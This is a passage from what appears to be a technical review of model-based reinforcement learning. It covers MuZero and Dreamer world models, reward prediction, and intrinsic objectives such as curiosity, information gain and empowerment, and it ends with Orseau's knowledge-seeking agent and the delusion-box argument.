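To train these functions, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes its beginning and applies g five times with the actions that the agent actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

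loss = Σ [error(reward observed, rᵏ) + error(return, vᵏ) + error(search policy, pᵏ)], summed over k = 0 to 5

The loss also includes a small penalty on large network weights. The return is the final result in a board game, and in Atari it is the sum of several real rewards plus an estimate of the rest. No term compares sᵏ with the encoding of the later observation, so the hidden states needn't resemble the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that these states have "no semantics of environment state attached". The gradients from the reward, value and policy terms run through all three functions. In Dreamer, by contrast, the representation is learned first, and the value estimates use it without changing it.

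The search policy comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that grows a tree of imagined moves from the current hidden state. Each simulation follows moves that look good on the current estimates, applies g to add a new hidden state to the tree, and passes the resulting value back up. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chooses a move with probability proportional to how often the search took it. f learns to predict those proportions, so later searches start from a better policy. The whole loop depends on the environment's reward, which in Go is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

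MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human score, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best previous agent, which had no model. In Go, the learned model also supported much deeper search than in training. With 10 seconds per move instead of 0.1, MuZero still played as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari, the gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

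### What a latent state may throw away

Why should a model work if its states don't describe the environment? Schrittwieser and colleagues answer with value equivalence, which for them means that a trajectory through the model earns the same total reward as the matching trajectory in the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make the idea precise with the Bellman operator, which performs one step of a value calculation. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, it returns

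T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

the expected reward for the next action A plus the discounted value of the next state S′. If one starts from any v and applies T_π again and again, the result converges to v_π, the true value function of π. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator, T̃_π.

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

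T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Larger sets make the condition stricter. In the limit, when Π contains every policy and V every possible function, the only model that can pass is a perfect copy of the environment, and the agent hasn't been able to ignore anything. Grimm and colleagues therefore relax the condition by comparing the results after k applications of the operator, and then let k grow without limit. Since the starting function no longer matters in the limit, what remains is a condition on the policies alone:

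ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π.

A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in a given set its true value, even if its intermediate predictions are wrong.

Suppose a lamp stands beside the table with the block, and at each step it is lit with probability 1/2, regardless of what the arm does. Suppose also that a model wrongly predicts that the lamp is always lit. Take the function v that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, let the reward at this step be 0, and set γ = 0.9. The environment's operator gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the model's gives 0.9, so the model fails the stricter test. But the reward depends only on the block, so no policy's value depends on the lamp, and the model can still pass the proper test. More generally, Grimm and colleagues prove that if the state splits into parts x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, then a proper value-equivalent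 model may give y any dynamics.

If Π contains every policy, the best policy in such a model is also the best in the environment, because the model gives every policy its true value. Grimm and colleagues show that it is enough for Π to include every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

Nobody can train a model on every policy. If Π omits a policy, the model may assign it any value, and if that policy is the only optimal one, planning may miss it. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, which partly explains why MuZero works. They also use this connection to modify MuZero and report a small but significant improvement on Atari. But MuZero's data come only from policies it has followed, and in tests its model has evaluated unfamiliar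 policies inaccurately.

The theory also ties the latent state to one reward. If the designer later rewards the arm for switching the lamp off, or penalizes it for knocking the lamp over, a model that learned only from the block's reward may not represent the lamp. Leaving out details that don't affect the original reward makes the model simpler, but a new objective that depends on those details can't be defined on its latent state.

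### Which signals shape the latent state

In MuZero, the reward defines the latent state as well as the objective. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues accept that predicting rewards alone should be enough, given a large and varied dataset. But when data is limited and rewards are rare, they expect an agent to do better if it also learns about observations that correlate with reward.

They tested this on DreamerV2 by removing one learning signal at a time. In one variant, the reward head still learned to predict reward from the latent state, but its gradients no longer changed how that state was learned. The other variant blocked the decoder's gradients in the same way. The score is the agent's result as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and averaged over 55 Atari games. The last column compares each variant with the full agent game by game.

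| DreamerV2 variant | Score, relative to world record | Median, relative to a professional gamer | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | – |
| Reward gradients cut | 0.24 | 1.68 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients cut | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The agent plays very poorly without the image gradients, but almost as well as before without the reward gradients. Hafner and colleagues suggest that representations without a bias towards past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Removing the reward gradients does lower the uncapped average score relative to the gamer, from 11.33 to 6.18, though a few games with very high scores dominate that average. Experiments with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, which stopped either the reconstruction gradients or those from reward and value prediction, also showed that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

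These experiments show that Dreamer's world model does most of its compression without using information about the task. Dreamer therefore fits the division of labour better than MuZero does, and a designer can attach a different reward to the same codes. But reconstruction gives more weight to things that cover more of the image. On Video Pinball, where the entire reward depends on the ball, DreamerV2 did worse than the model-free agents. Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction did little to train the encoder to represent the ball because it takes up a single pixel.

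MuZero succeeds without any image gradients, which seems to contradict the DreamerV2 result. The quantity of data may explain part of the difference, since MuZero used 20 billion frames of Atari, a hundred times as many as DreamerV2. It can't explain all of it, because a second version of MuZero, which reran its search on old games with the latest network, reached a median of 731 per cent of the human score on 200 million frames. The amount of information in the training targets probably matters more. Without image gradients, DreamerV2 had little to learn from besides a reward, usually 0, and a flag for the end of the episode. MuZero has a value and a full set of move probabilities to predict at every step, even when no reward arrives.

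*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) gives this explanation some support. It modifies DreamerV3 by stopping the decoder's gradients and replacing reconstruction with two prediction tasks. One predicts the value from the latent state, as in MuZero, and the other predicts the action the agent has just taken from the previous latent state and the features of the new image. If a block has moved left between two frames, the arm probably pushed it left. The pattern on a television in the background doesn't help predict the action, so this task doesn't train the encoder to keep it. Burchi and Timofte say the action task is especially useful when rewards are extremely sparse. They also found that without batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations across each batch of examples, the latent states collapsed to constant or uninformative values.

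MuDreamer tests this result by replacing the backgrounds of simulated control tasks with unrelated real-world videos. Its agent was more robust to them than other variants without reconstruction, and more robust than DreamerV3, which used its capacity to model the details of the videos. On the Atari benchmark that allows only 400,000 frames, it performed about as well as DreamerV3 and trained faster. So an agent with little data doesn't need to reconstruct images, but it still needs some dense signal besides the reward. Part of that signal in MuDreamer is about what the agent can influence, which the designer's reward doesn't specify.

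### How well reward heads predict reward

A latent state that keeps the right information doesn't help if the reward head predicts the wrong reward from it. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on four tasks: a robot arm at a desk, a robot hand turning a block, a wheel loader dumping rocks into a truck, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. All four give rare, large rewards for completing part of the task. The reward heads missed most of these rewards unless they were easy to predict.

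The policies failed in matching ways. At the desk, the reward head didn't reliably detect when the second job was complete, and the policy never got past the first. The wheel loader often dropped its rocks beside the truck. The λ-return example predicts both failures, because the actor learns to avoid success when a successful rollout has no predicted reward at the end.

Rewards are hard to predict partly because the camera doesn't show exactly when they arrive. When a block touches the inside of a bin, the frame before contact looks much like the frame after. Lee and colleagues attribute the missed rewards to the usual squared error. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 5 and the reward head predicts it at step 4, the head is wrong at both steps and the total error is 2, whereas predicting 0 throughout gives an error of only 1. This explanation is incomplete, because a head that was unsure between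 the two steps could predict 0.5 at each, for a total error of 0.5. Having few examples of the reward also contributes. When Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward, the desk robot improved, though it learned more slowly than with their own remedy. A larger reward head made almost no difference.

Their remedy spreads each recorded reward over the neighbouring steps, keeping the total the same, so that a prediction a step or two off is penalized less. The agent trains only on the smoothed rewards. Smoothing significantly improved performance on the desk, hand and wheel-loader tasks. In Crafter, the reward head detected rewards more accurately for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached, with a reward counted as detected if the head predicted more than half of it at the exact step.

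In Crafter, however, the agent scored lower than unmodified DreamerV3 with the two forms of smoothing that spread a reward both forwards and backwards in time. Lee and colleagues think such smoothing makes the head predict rewards before the event that earns them, which produces false positives. To check this, they smoothed in one direction at a time. Spreading rewards only to later steps worked best, spreading them both ways came next, and spreading them only to earlier steps was worst. Their plots show a corresponding increase in false positives. The results come from few training runs, three per method in the main comparison, but the ordering fits their explanation.

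If the reward head misses a real reward, the actor doesn't learn to seek it in imagination, whereas a false alarm teaches the actor to pursue a reward that doesn't exist. In Crafter, the smoothed head detected more real rewards but produced a worse agent, so choosing a head by detection rate alone would have been a mistake. Smoothing can also change the objective itself. Lee and colleagues prove that spreading rewards only to later steps leaves the best policy unchanged, but their proof doesn't cover smoothing that draws on future rewards.

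An agent that keeps acting can recover from both kinds of error, though it may take a long time. A similar problem can arise at the start of training, when a randomly initialised reward head can predict large rewards and delay learning. DreamerV3 prevents this by setting the head's output weights to zero, so that every prediction starts at 0. If the head and the critic later share an error, the critic can still be corrected because it also trains on recorded rewards, which don't depend on the head. Further practice doesn't correct errors in the reward itself, because the head learns to predict whatever arrives through the reward channel, including a signal that the arm produced by pressing the sensor.

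### Dreamer 4: a reward head on a pretrained video model

The earlier agents learned the world model, the reward head and the policy together while they played. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead train Dreamer 4 to predict video first and introduce the reward only afterwards. The training data are 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid contractors played with mouse and keyboard. A network with 400 million parameters learns to compress the frames by reconstructing them. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the next compressed frame from the past ones and the player's actions.

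In a second phase, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap add inputs to the transformer that name a task, and they train small heads on the corresponding outputs to predict the players' actions and the reward. The rest of the transformer has no access to these inputs, so the predicted future depends on the player's actions but not on the task. This prevents the model from predicting success just because the task calls for it. In the third phase, they freeze the transformer and train the policy and a value head on imagined play, with rewards from the reward head.

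The rewards come from the recordings' event log. For each of 20 tasks, a step earns 1 if the log shows that the player accomplished the task at that step and 0 otherwise. Because such steps are rare, half of the training sequences are selected to include a success, much like the resampling that Lee and colleagues tried. Hafner and colleagues trained the video prediction only on the other half, to avoid "optimistic generations". A world model trained on too many successes would presumably predict them too often, and the policy would then train in a simulation where success came more easily than in the real environment.

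Dreamer 4 played a thousand 60-minute episodes in random Minecraft worlds, guided towards diamonds by a fixed sequence of tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of the episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a large pretrained model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. DreamerV3 found them far more reliably, but it had 100 million steps of practice in the game and an easier way of breaking blocks.

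The results agree with the earlier studies of gradients. A policy trained only to imitate the players did better when it started from the video model's representations than from Gemma 3's, and updating the whole transformer in the later phase, instead of only the heads, helped slightly more. A world model trained without a task can thus supply most of what the reward head needs. Adding a task no longer requires relearning the world model, which weakens Mylonas and Spyropoulos's objection that a new goal may require a new reward predictor. It still requires finding and labelling recorded examples of the new task.

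But Dreamer 4 gives up the correction that the argument for environment reward relied on, because its agent never acts in the game while it learns. If the policy finds a sequence of actions that the reward head overrates, the training data never gain a real attempt that gets less reward than predicted. Two features of the training partly make up for this. The policy is penalized for moving away from a frozen copy of itself that imitates the human players, so the effective objective is the predicted reward plus a preference for doing roughly what people did. The update also uses only the sign of each advantage, which is the return minus the critic's estimate. A large overestimate of the reward therefore pushes the policy no harder than a small one, though it still pushes it in the wrong direction.

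These measures limit the damage from a wrong prediction but do not reveal it. To test how far the world model could be trusted, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The model simulated 14 of 16 tasks correctly, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. They also report that the model's memory reaches back only 9.6 seconds and that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If an imagined item changed into an iron pickaxe by itself, the policy could earn a reward for it, and an agent that never enters the real game would have no chance to discover the error.

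## The view behind curiosity and empowerment: let the model's own knowledge and control define the objective

In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues could base rewards on a list of items or a log of human play, but a robot arm alone with a block on a table has no such source of reward. Most of what the arm could discover there would never earn a reward, and each new task would need new labels.

Supporters of intrinsic objectives reply that the agent has a signal at every step. Its world model predicts some pushes well and others badly, and some of its actions move the block while others move nothing. The agent can compute that signal from either fact without a sensor, a person or a photograph. It also learns about the whole table rather than the route to one corner, so one period of exploration can serve many later tasks. Orseau went further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), arguing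 that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it needs a teacher to supply its rewards. He proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world optimally.

### Four numbers an agent can compute for itself

Prediction error is the simplest. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, define the reward for taking action a in state x as the expected surprise of the outcome x′ under the agent's model:

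r(x, a) = −E[log p(x′ | x, a)]

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1/8 to the block tipping over when the arm pushes it near the top, and the block always tips. The agent first earns a reward of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, for the push. As training raises the probability towards 1, the reward falls towards 0 and the agent has a reason to try something else. When the forecast is a vector, the squared distance between forecast and outcome can serve as the reward.

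Information gain rewards learning instead of error. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, write the expected gain from an action as

I(x′; w | x, a) = H(x′ | x, a) − H(x′ | w, x, a),

where H is entropy, the average surprise of an outcome. This takes the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts whatever uncertainty would remain if it knew the dynamics exactly. Suppose the agent thinks the block is equally likely to be loose or glued down. The outcome of a push has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and knowing about the glue would remove all of it. The push is therefore worth 0.69 nats, and repeating it is worth nothing. A fair coin also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but knowing the coin perfectly would remove none of it, so a toss is worth nothing.

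No network can compute this exactly, because it would have to track every plausible setting of its own parameters. Many deep agents use a different quantity, the KL divergence between the latent state inferred with the new observation and the one forecast without it:

r = KL[q(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ p(z′ | z, a)]

A Dreamer agent's training tries to reduce this same divergence. *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity* (de Tinguy, Remmery and colleagues, 2023) used it to reward a wheeled robot for exploring. Suppose the forecast gives equal probability to the block being in the left or right half of a closed box. If opening the box shows the block on the left, the agent's reward is ln 2.

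Researchers call both quantities information gain, but the latent divergence measures what an image reveals about the present situation, while Sekar and colleagues' formula measures what it reveals about how the world works. Every toss of a fair coin earns 0.69 nats by the latent measure, even if the agent understands the coin perfectly, because the image still reveals which side came up.

Ensemble disagreement approximates the gain about the dynamics. The agent trains K small predictors from different starting weights and takes the variance of their forecasts μₖ around their mean μ′:

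D = Σ (μₖ − μ′)² / (K − 1)

If three predictors expect a push to move the block 2, 4 and 6 cm, their disagreement is (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4. After some practice they might predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 cm, and the disagreement drops to 0.01. Sekar and colleagues link disagreement to information gain by treating each predictor as a Gaussian with the same fixed variance. The remaining uncertainty H(x′ | w, x, a) is then a constant, so maximising the gain means maximising the entropy of the mixture of forecasts. That entropy has no convenient formula, but it is greatest when the means lie far apart, so they use the variance of the means instead.

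Empowerment concerns control instead of knowledge. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define it on latent states as the largest mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, over all ways ω of choosing actions:

E(z) = max over ω of I(Z′; A | z) = max over ω of [H(Z′ | z) − H(Z′ | A, z)]

With the block in the middle of the table, four pushes lead to four places, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the pushes leave the block where it is, so there are only three outcomes. The best choice of actions makes them equally likely, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On a sheet of ice that sends the block to a random place whatever the arm does, empowerment is 0, however many places the block can reach. Finding the best choice of actions takes a lot of computation with a network, so Mantiuk and colleagues calculate empowerment for their Dreamer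 agent as if it picked actions uniformly at random. In the corner, that gives outcome probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, or 1.5 bits.

### What changes when the agent measures codes

All four quantities can be defined on raw images, but latent states make some of them much easier to plan with. Ensemble disagreement can be computed from just a latent state and an action, so the agent can calculate this reward for pushes it has only imagined. Prediction error and the latent divergence require the real next image. To use either in imagination, the agent needs another network to predict it, just as a reward head predicts reward from the environment.

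The encoder also determines what the agent is curious about. When surprise is measured in pixels, a flickering shadow can outweigh the block because it covers more of the image, and a good encoder can discard the shadow. But if the encoder discards the felt on one side of the block, the agent won't be curious about the felt, because turning the block over produces no surprise in the codes.

The unit of measurement also changes during training. Unlike a disagreement measured in square centimetres, a disagreement between codes depends on how the encoder currently scales them. Sekar and colleagues multiplied their disagreement by 10,000 because this improved performance in some environments. They note that the reward for visiting a given state changes as the world model and ensemble learn. Part of that change is intended, since familiar states should earn less reward, but the reward alone doesn't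 show whether it fell because the agent learned about the state or because the codes changed.

### Plan2Explore: explore first, learn the task later

Sekar and colleagues built Plan2Explore, the best-known test of the idea. The agent first collects a few random episodes and trains a Dreamer-style world model on them, along with an ensemble of five predictors that forecast the 1,024 features of the next encoded image. It then trains a policy in imagination to seek states where the predictors disagree, uses that policy to collect new data, and repeats the cycle. When exploration ends, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label the stored experience, trains a reward head, and learns the task entirely in imagination.

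They tested it on 20 simulated control tasks with 64 by 64 colour images and three training runs per experiment. The table gives some of the scores after 3.5 million environment steps, out of a maximum of 1,000 per task. The curiosity agent used the world model's training loss as its reward. The last column shows Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Dreamer with reward |
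|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Sekar and colleagues conclude that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, which is trained with rewards. Plan2Explore averaged 81 per cent of Dreamer's score and beat it on two tasks, which is impressive for an agent that practised without knowing the task, but it fell far behind on Quadruped Walk. About half of its average lead over the curiosity agent comes from Pendulum Swingup alone. On four tasks, random actions produced better training data than Plan2Explore did.

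Their experiment with the cheetah, a simulated running animal, supports the view more directly. A Dreamer agent trained only to run forward did about as badly as random exploration when its data was used to learn running backward or flipping. Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks with a single model. Training on one reward thus gave Dreamer a good model of only the part of the world relevant to that reward.

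Planning was essential to the result. An agent that could look only one step beyond states it had already visited, and so mostly sought novelty retrospectively, scored 1.4 on Pendulum Swingup, against 793 for Plan2Explore. In another test, on eight tasks, agents explored for a million steps without reward and then had 150,000 steps with it. Plan2Explore averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps.

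In all of these tests, the intrinsic objective determines which data the agent collects, but someone must then define the task with a reward function. Plan2Explore therefore supports the claim that an agent can postpone its need for a teacher, which is weaker than Orseau's claim.

### The noisy television

A television showing static stands beside the table. Each frame is unlike the last, and no amount of watching makes the next one predictable. An agent that seeks surprise could sit in front of it forever. This is the standard objection to curiosity, and it follows from the definition. The expected surprise of an outcome splits into two parts:

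−E[log p(x′ | x, a)] = H(x′ | x, a) + KL[true dynamics ‖ model]

Learning can reduce the divergence to 0, but the entropy remains. As Jarrett and colleagues put it, prediction error converges to the entropy of the outcome, so the agent ends up preferring whatever is most random. The measures respond to a coin in different ways:

| Objective | Push with an unknown but fixed result | The same push once learned | Fair coin once learned |
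|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Divergence between latent states | High | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Information about the dynamics | High | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | High | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | Depends on the other pushes | Depends on the other pushes | 0, if no action changes the odds |

Training the encoder to predict the agent's own actions, as MuDreamer does, can filter out static that the agent doesn't influence. But the filter can fail if the arm holds the remote control and a new pattern appears whenever it presses a button, because the pattern then depends on the action.

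Jarrett and colleagues show the effect in a small maze with four block elements, using a tracker behind each to record how far the agent gets. Their baseline, BYOL-Explore, is a strong curiosity method that rewards the error in predicting an encoding of future images. Its agent passed all four blocks when nothing was random, but got little further than the second when the blocks moved at random. In another version, doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels, and the agent repeatedly chose to do nothing.

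### First reply: disagreement that fades with data

Predictors trained on static all learn its average, so they come to agree even though none of them can predict the next frame. In the coin example, each predictor converges on 0.5 heads. Plan2Explore rewards disagreement rather than prediction error, so it shouldn't get stuck at the television.

How well this reply works depends on how quickly the predictors agree. If each one estimates the average from its own n samples of noise with variance σ², their estimates still differ with a variance of about σ²/n. Full-screen static has many dimensions, so the predictors can keep disagreeing about it for some time. Jarrett and colleagues have the opposite worry, that large networks often agree too early and the agent stops exploring things it hasn't learned. They also note that training many models takes a lot of compute.

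Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, give the most recent evidence, along with an improvement to the reward. Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately, so an imagined trajectory that visits the same puzzling spot 15 times earns the full reward each time. Conditional information gain, or CIG, pays for what a step adds to the steps before it. The derivation starts from the information that a whole trajectory gives about the model, given the stored data 𝒟, and splits it up by the chain rule:

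I(w; s₁, …, s_T | 𝒟) = Σ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, 𝒟)

To make this computable, Joseph and colleagues replace the distribution over models with an ensemble and build a table K whose entry Kⱼₜ measures how similar the ensemble's disagreements are at steps j and t. The reward for step t becomes

rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − redundancyₜ)

Here Kₜₜ is the ordinary disagreement, σ²d is the estimated noise summed over the d latent dimensions, and the redundancy is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already explain. Suppose two imagined pushes each have a disagreement of 4, and the noise term is 1. If they probe unrelated gaps in the model's knowledge, the redundancy is 0 and each gets a reward of ln 5, or 1.61. If they probe the same gap, K₁₂ is also 4, so the redundancy of the second push is 4²/5 = 3.2 and its reward is only ln 1.8, or 0.59. Plan2Explore would give both pushes the same reward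 in either case.

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, six gridworlds and six with simulated robots. All methods were built on DreamerV2, with five runs each. Five tasks had added noise that depended on the agent's actions. On the three noisy gridworlds, every method without an ensemble fell to near-zero success, as did one ensemble method that multiplied disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode. Plan2Explore and CIG kept succeeding, and CIG did better.

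They call both methods immune to the distractor by construction, but in their own results Plan2Explore lost coverage when the noise appeared in a maze for a four-legged robot, while CIG kept nearly all of its coverage. CIG also had the best aggregate scores, though it did not lead on every task. In one gridworld without the distractor, a method that spreads out the states it visits achieved about twice as many successes as CIG, and on an easy manipulation task Plan2Explore reached full coverage first.

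Despite its name, CIG's reward also does not strictly measure information gain. A reward that follows the derivation exactly runs out almost at once, because five predictors can distinguish only a few possibilities. Joseph and colleagues fix this by discarding most of the detail in the predictors' disagreements. The fix was necessary, since the version without it stopped exploring early in training in their ablation. However, they acknowledge that the resulting reward no longer bounds the true information gain, so CIG is best judged by the exploration it produces.

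### Second reply: curiosity in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues keep a single model but measure how well the agent can explain an outcome afterwards, rather than how well it could predict it. For example, someone who bets that a die will show a six can't predict the roll. But if they know the game and are told that the die showed a three, they can tell that they lost, so they have nothing more to learn from another bet.

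The agent therefore learns a hindsight vector z from each completed transition and tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. Two errors make up its reward:

r = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action

Without the second part, z could copy the outcome, so every reconstruction would be perfect and the reward would always be 0. Penalising z's dependence on the state and action forces it to carry only what can't be predicted from them. For the television, z holds the random pattern, the reconstruction succeeds and the reward goes to 0. For an unfamiliar push, z can't hold the rule that connects the push to its result, so the error remains until the model learns that rule.

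Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, this reward is at least the KL divergence between the true dynamics and the model. They also prove that it falls to zero once learning is complete. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics. The practical version estimates the dependence term by comparing each z with a batch of others. This estimate becomes exact only with an unlimited batch and an ideal comparison network.

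In the maze, the hindsight agent passed the blocks under every kind of noise, including noise that the agent itself could switch on. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with randomly repeated actions, it explored most of the rooms while BYOL-Explore made almost no progress. Without the randomness, the two did equally well. The hindsight agent also improved on most of the ten hardest exploration games, but this evidence is weaker because there was only one run per game.

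*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) describes a related method that needs neither an ensemble nor a hindsight vector. It predicts a later observation twice, once without the latest image and once with it, and rewards the reduction in error. A frame of static doesn't help to predict later frames, so both errors are large and their difference is near 0. A glimpse of the block behind an obstacle might raise the probability of a later image from 1/4 to nearly 1, for a reward of about 1.39 nats. Like the latent divergence, this reward measures information about the present situation, but it counts only information that helps to predict later observations.

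### Curiosity about codes that keep changing

Mantiuk and colleagues tested the intrinsic objectives in the same small worlds to see how they interact with learning. Their gridworld had walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. One agent was given its position and direction as its state, while the other, a DreamerV3 agent, had to learn its latent codes from pixels.

With ready-made states, the agent that sought information discovered the most but often died, because it kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed alive in its starting corner but discovered almost nothing. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. The Dreamer agents showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The one that sought empowerment explored its first room but never got through the gap leading out.

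Mantiuk and colleagues tested agents in environments with and without danger and randomness, and their results show how learned latent states can mislead an agent. Each agent trained on one intrinsic reward and then faced new layouts with an ordinary reward. Agents trained on information gain did well in predictable environments, but where walls moved at random, they watched the walls and rarely reached a goal. This doesn't contradict the theory, although Mantiuk and colleagues say it does. The theory concerns information about the dynamics, whereas their Dreamer agent was rewarded for divergence between latent states, which never fades for random events.

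Novelty failed for a different reason. The agent's reward for a code z was −log of the share of past visits that produced it, so a code seen 5 times in 1,000 gives a reward of 5.3 nats. The discrete part of a latent state like DreamerV2's can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, and changing one variable makes a new code. Mantiuk and colleagues found that a few dimensions of the learned states kept changing anyway, so the agent collected novelty rewards while seeing fewer different things and taking less varied actions than any other agent.

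Empowerment did better where the world was random, because it kept the agent moving to preserve its influence. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally matched or beat either alone. These worlds are tiny, and no one has shown that the combination would help a robot.

de Tinguy and colleagues' wheeled robot met a milder version of the same trouble in a real building. Using the latent divergence as its reward, it covered over 80 per cent of a room of 2 by 4 metres within 140,000 steps. In a space of 10 by 23 metres, it had covered only 60 per cent after 600,000. People had moved a chair and some cardboard boxes during the experiment, and the world model went on predicting them in their old places, so the robot treated familiar areas as new. A limited battery and the trips back to its charger also held it back, so the moved furniture explains only part of the shortfall.

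### The knowledge-seeking agent and its box

Orseau's original agent works in the same idealised setting as AIXI. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of everything it has seen. It therefore seeks observations that are unlikely under its candidate programs, because each one rules out many of them. A variant uses −log ξ(h), where ξ is AIXI's mixture. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that this variant is optimal in the long run in every deterministic computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in a random environment, noise distracts it from telling environments apart.

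Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, removed the flaw by rewarding the expected change in the agent's beliefs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the quantity as

E[gain] = Σ w_ν KL(ν ‖ ξ), summed over the candidate environments ν,

where w_ν is the current weight of ν. Suppose two candidates remain, one in which a lever always lights a lamp and one in which it never does, each with weight 1/2. The mixture predicts light with probability 1/2, each candidate differs from it by ln 2, and pulling the lever is worth 0.69 nats. If both candidates agree that a television shows static, neither differs from the mixture, and watching is worth nothing. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Their reward is the ideal that ensemble disagreement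 approximates.

Such an agent has little reason to use the delusion box, which would let it overwrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau argue that whatever program the agent puts in the box, its history remains consistent with every environment that contains such a box, so the probability of the history can't fall below the combined prior weight of those environments. If that combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰ and the true environment's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an agent behind the box can collect at most 10 bits, while an agent that observes the environment directly can collect up to 100. Strictly, the argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment, and it rules out only consistent use of the box. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

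A deep agent with a learned encoder might not leave the box alone. The argument assumes that the agent can work out what its own program will output, that evidence only removes hypotheses, and that the set of hypotheses stays fixed. A deep agent can violate all three assumptions.

An ideal agent learns nothing from a random-looking sequence that it programmed itself, because it can compute the sequence. But to a small network that can't compute it, the sequence is as surprising as random noise. Jarrett and colleagues' maze comes close to an experimental test, because the agent could cover its own view with random pixels by doing nothing. BYOL-Explore did this constantly, while the hindsight agent did not. Whether the argument holds for an agent with a weak predictor therefore depends on the agent's intrinsic objective.

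A neural network can also forget what it has learned, whereas a Bayesian agent never has to rule out the same program twice. If the network forgets what a corner of the table looks like, the agent can earn the same reward for learning it again. A changing encoder can have a similar effect even without forgetting, because an ensemble that agreed about the old codes may disagree about the new ones, and the agent is then rewarded for returning to familiar places.

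The novelty agent of Mantiuk and colleagues went further in this direction, collecting novelty from changes in its codes without needing a box. It influenced those changes indirectly. In a Dreamer agent, training the policy doesn't alter the encoder, but the policy decides which data the encoder learns from and can learn to stay wherever the codes keep shifting.

The box is a bigger problem for empowerment than for any measure of knowledge, because it gives the agent far more control than the block does. A choice of four pushes on the block gives 2 bits of empowerment. A box that lets the agent choose any of 1,024 pictures gives 10 bits, if the agent measures its influence on encoded images. This follows from the formula, but none of these experiments tested it.

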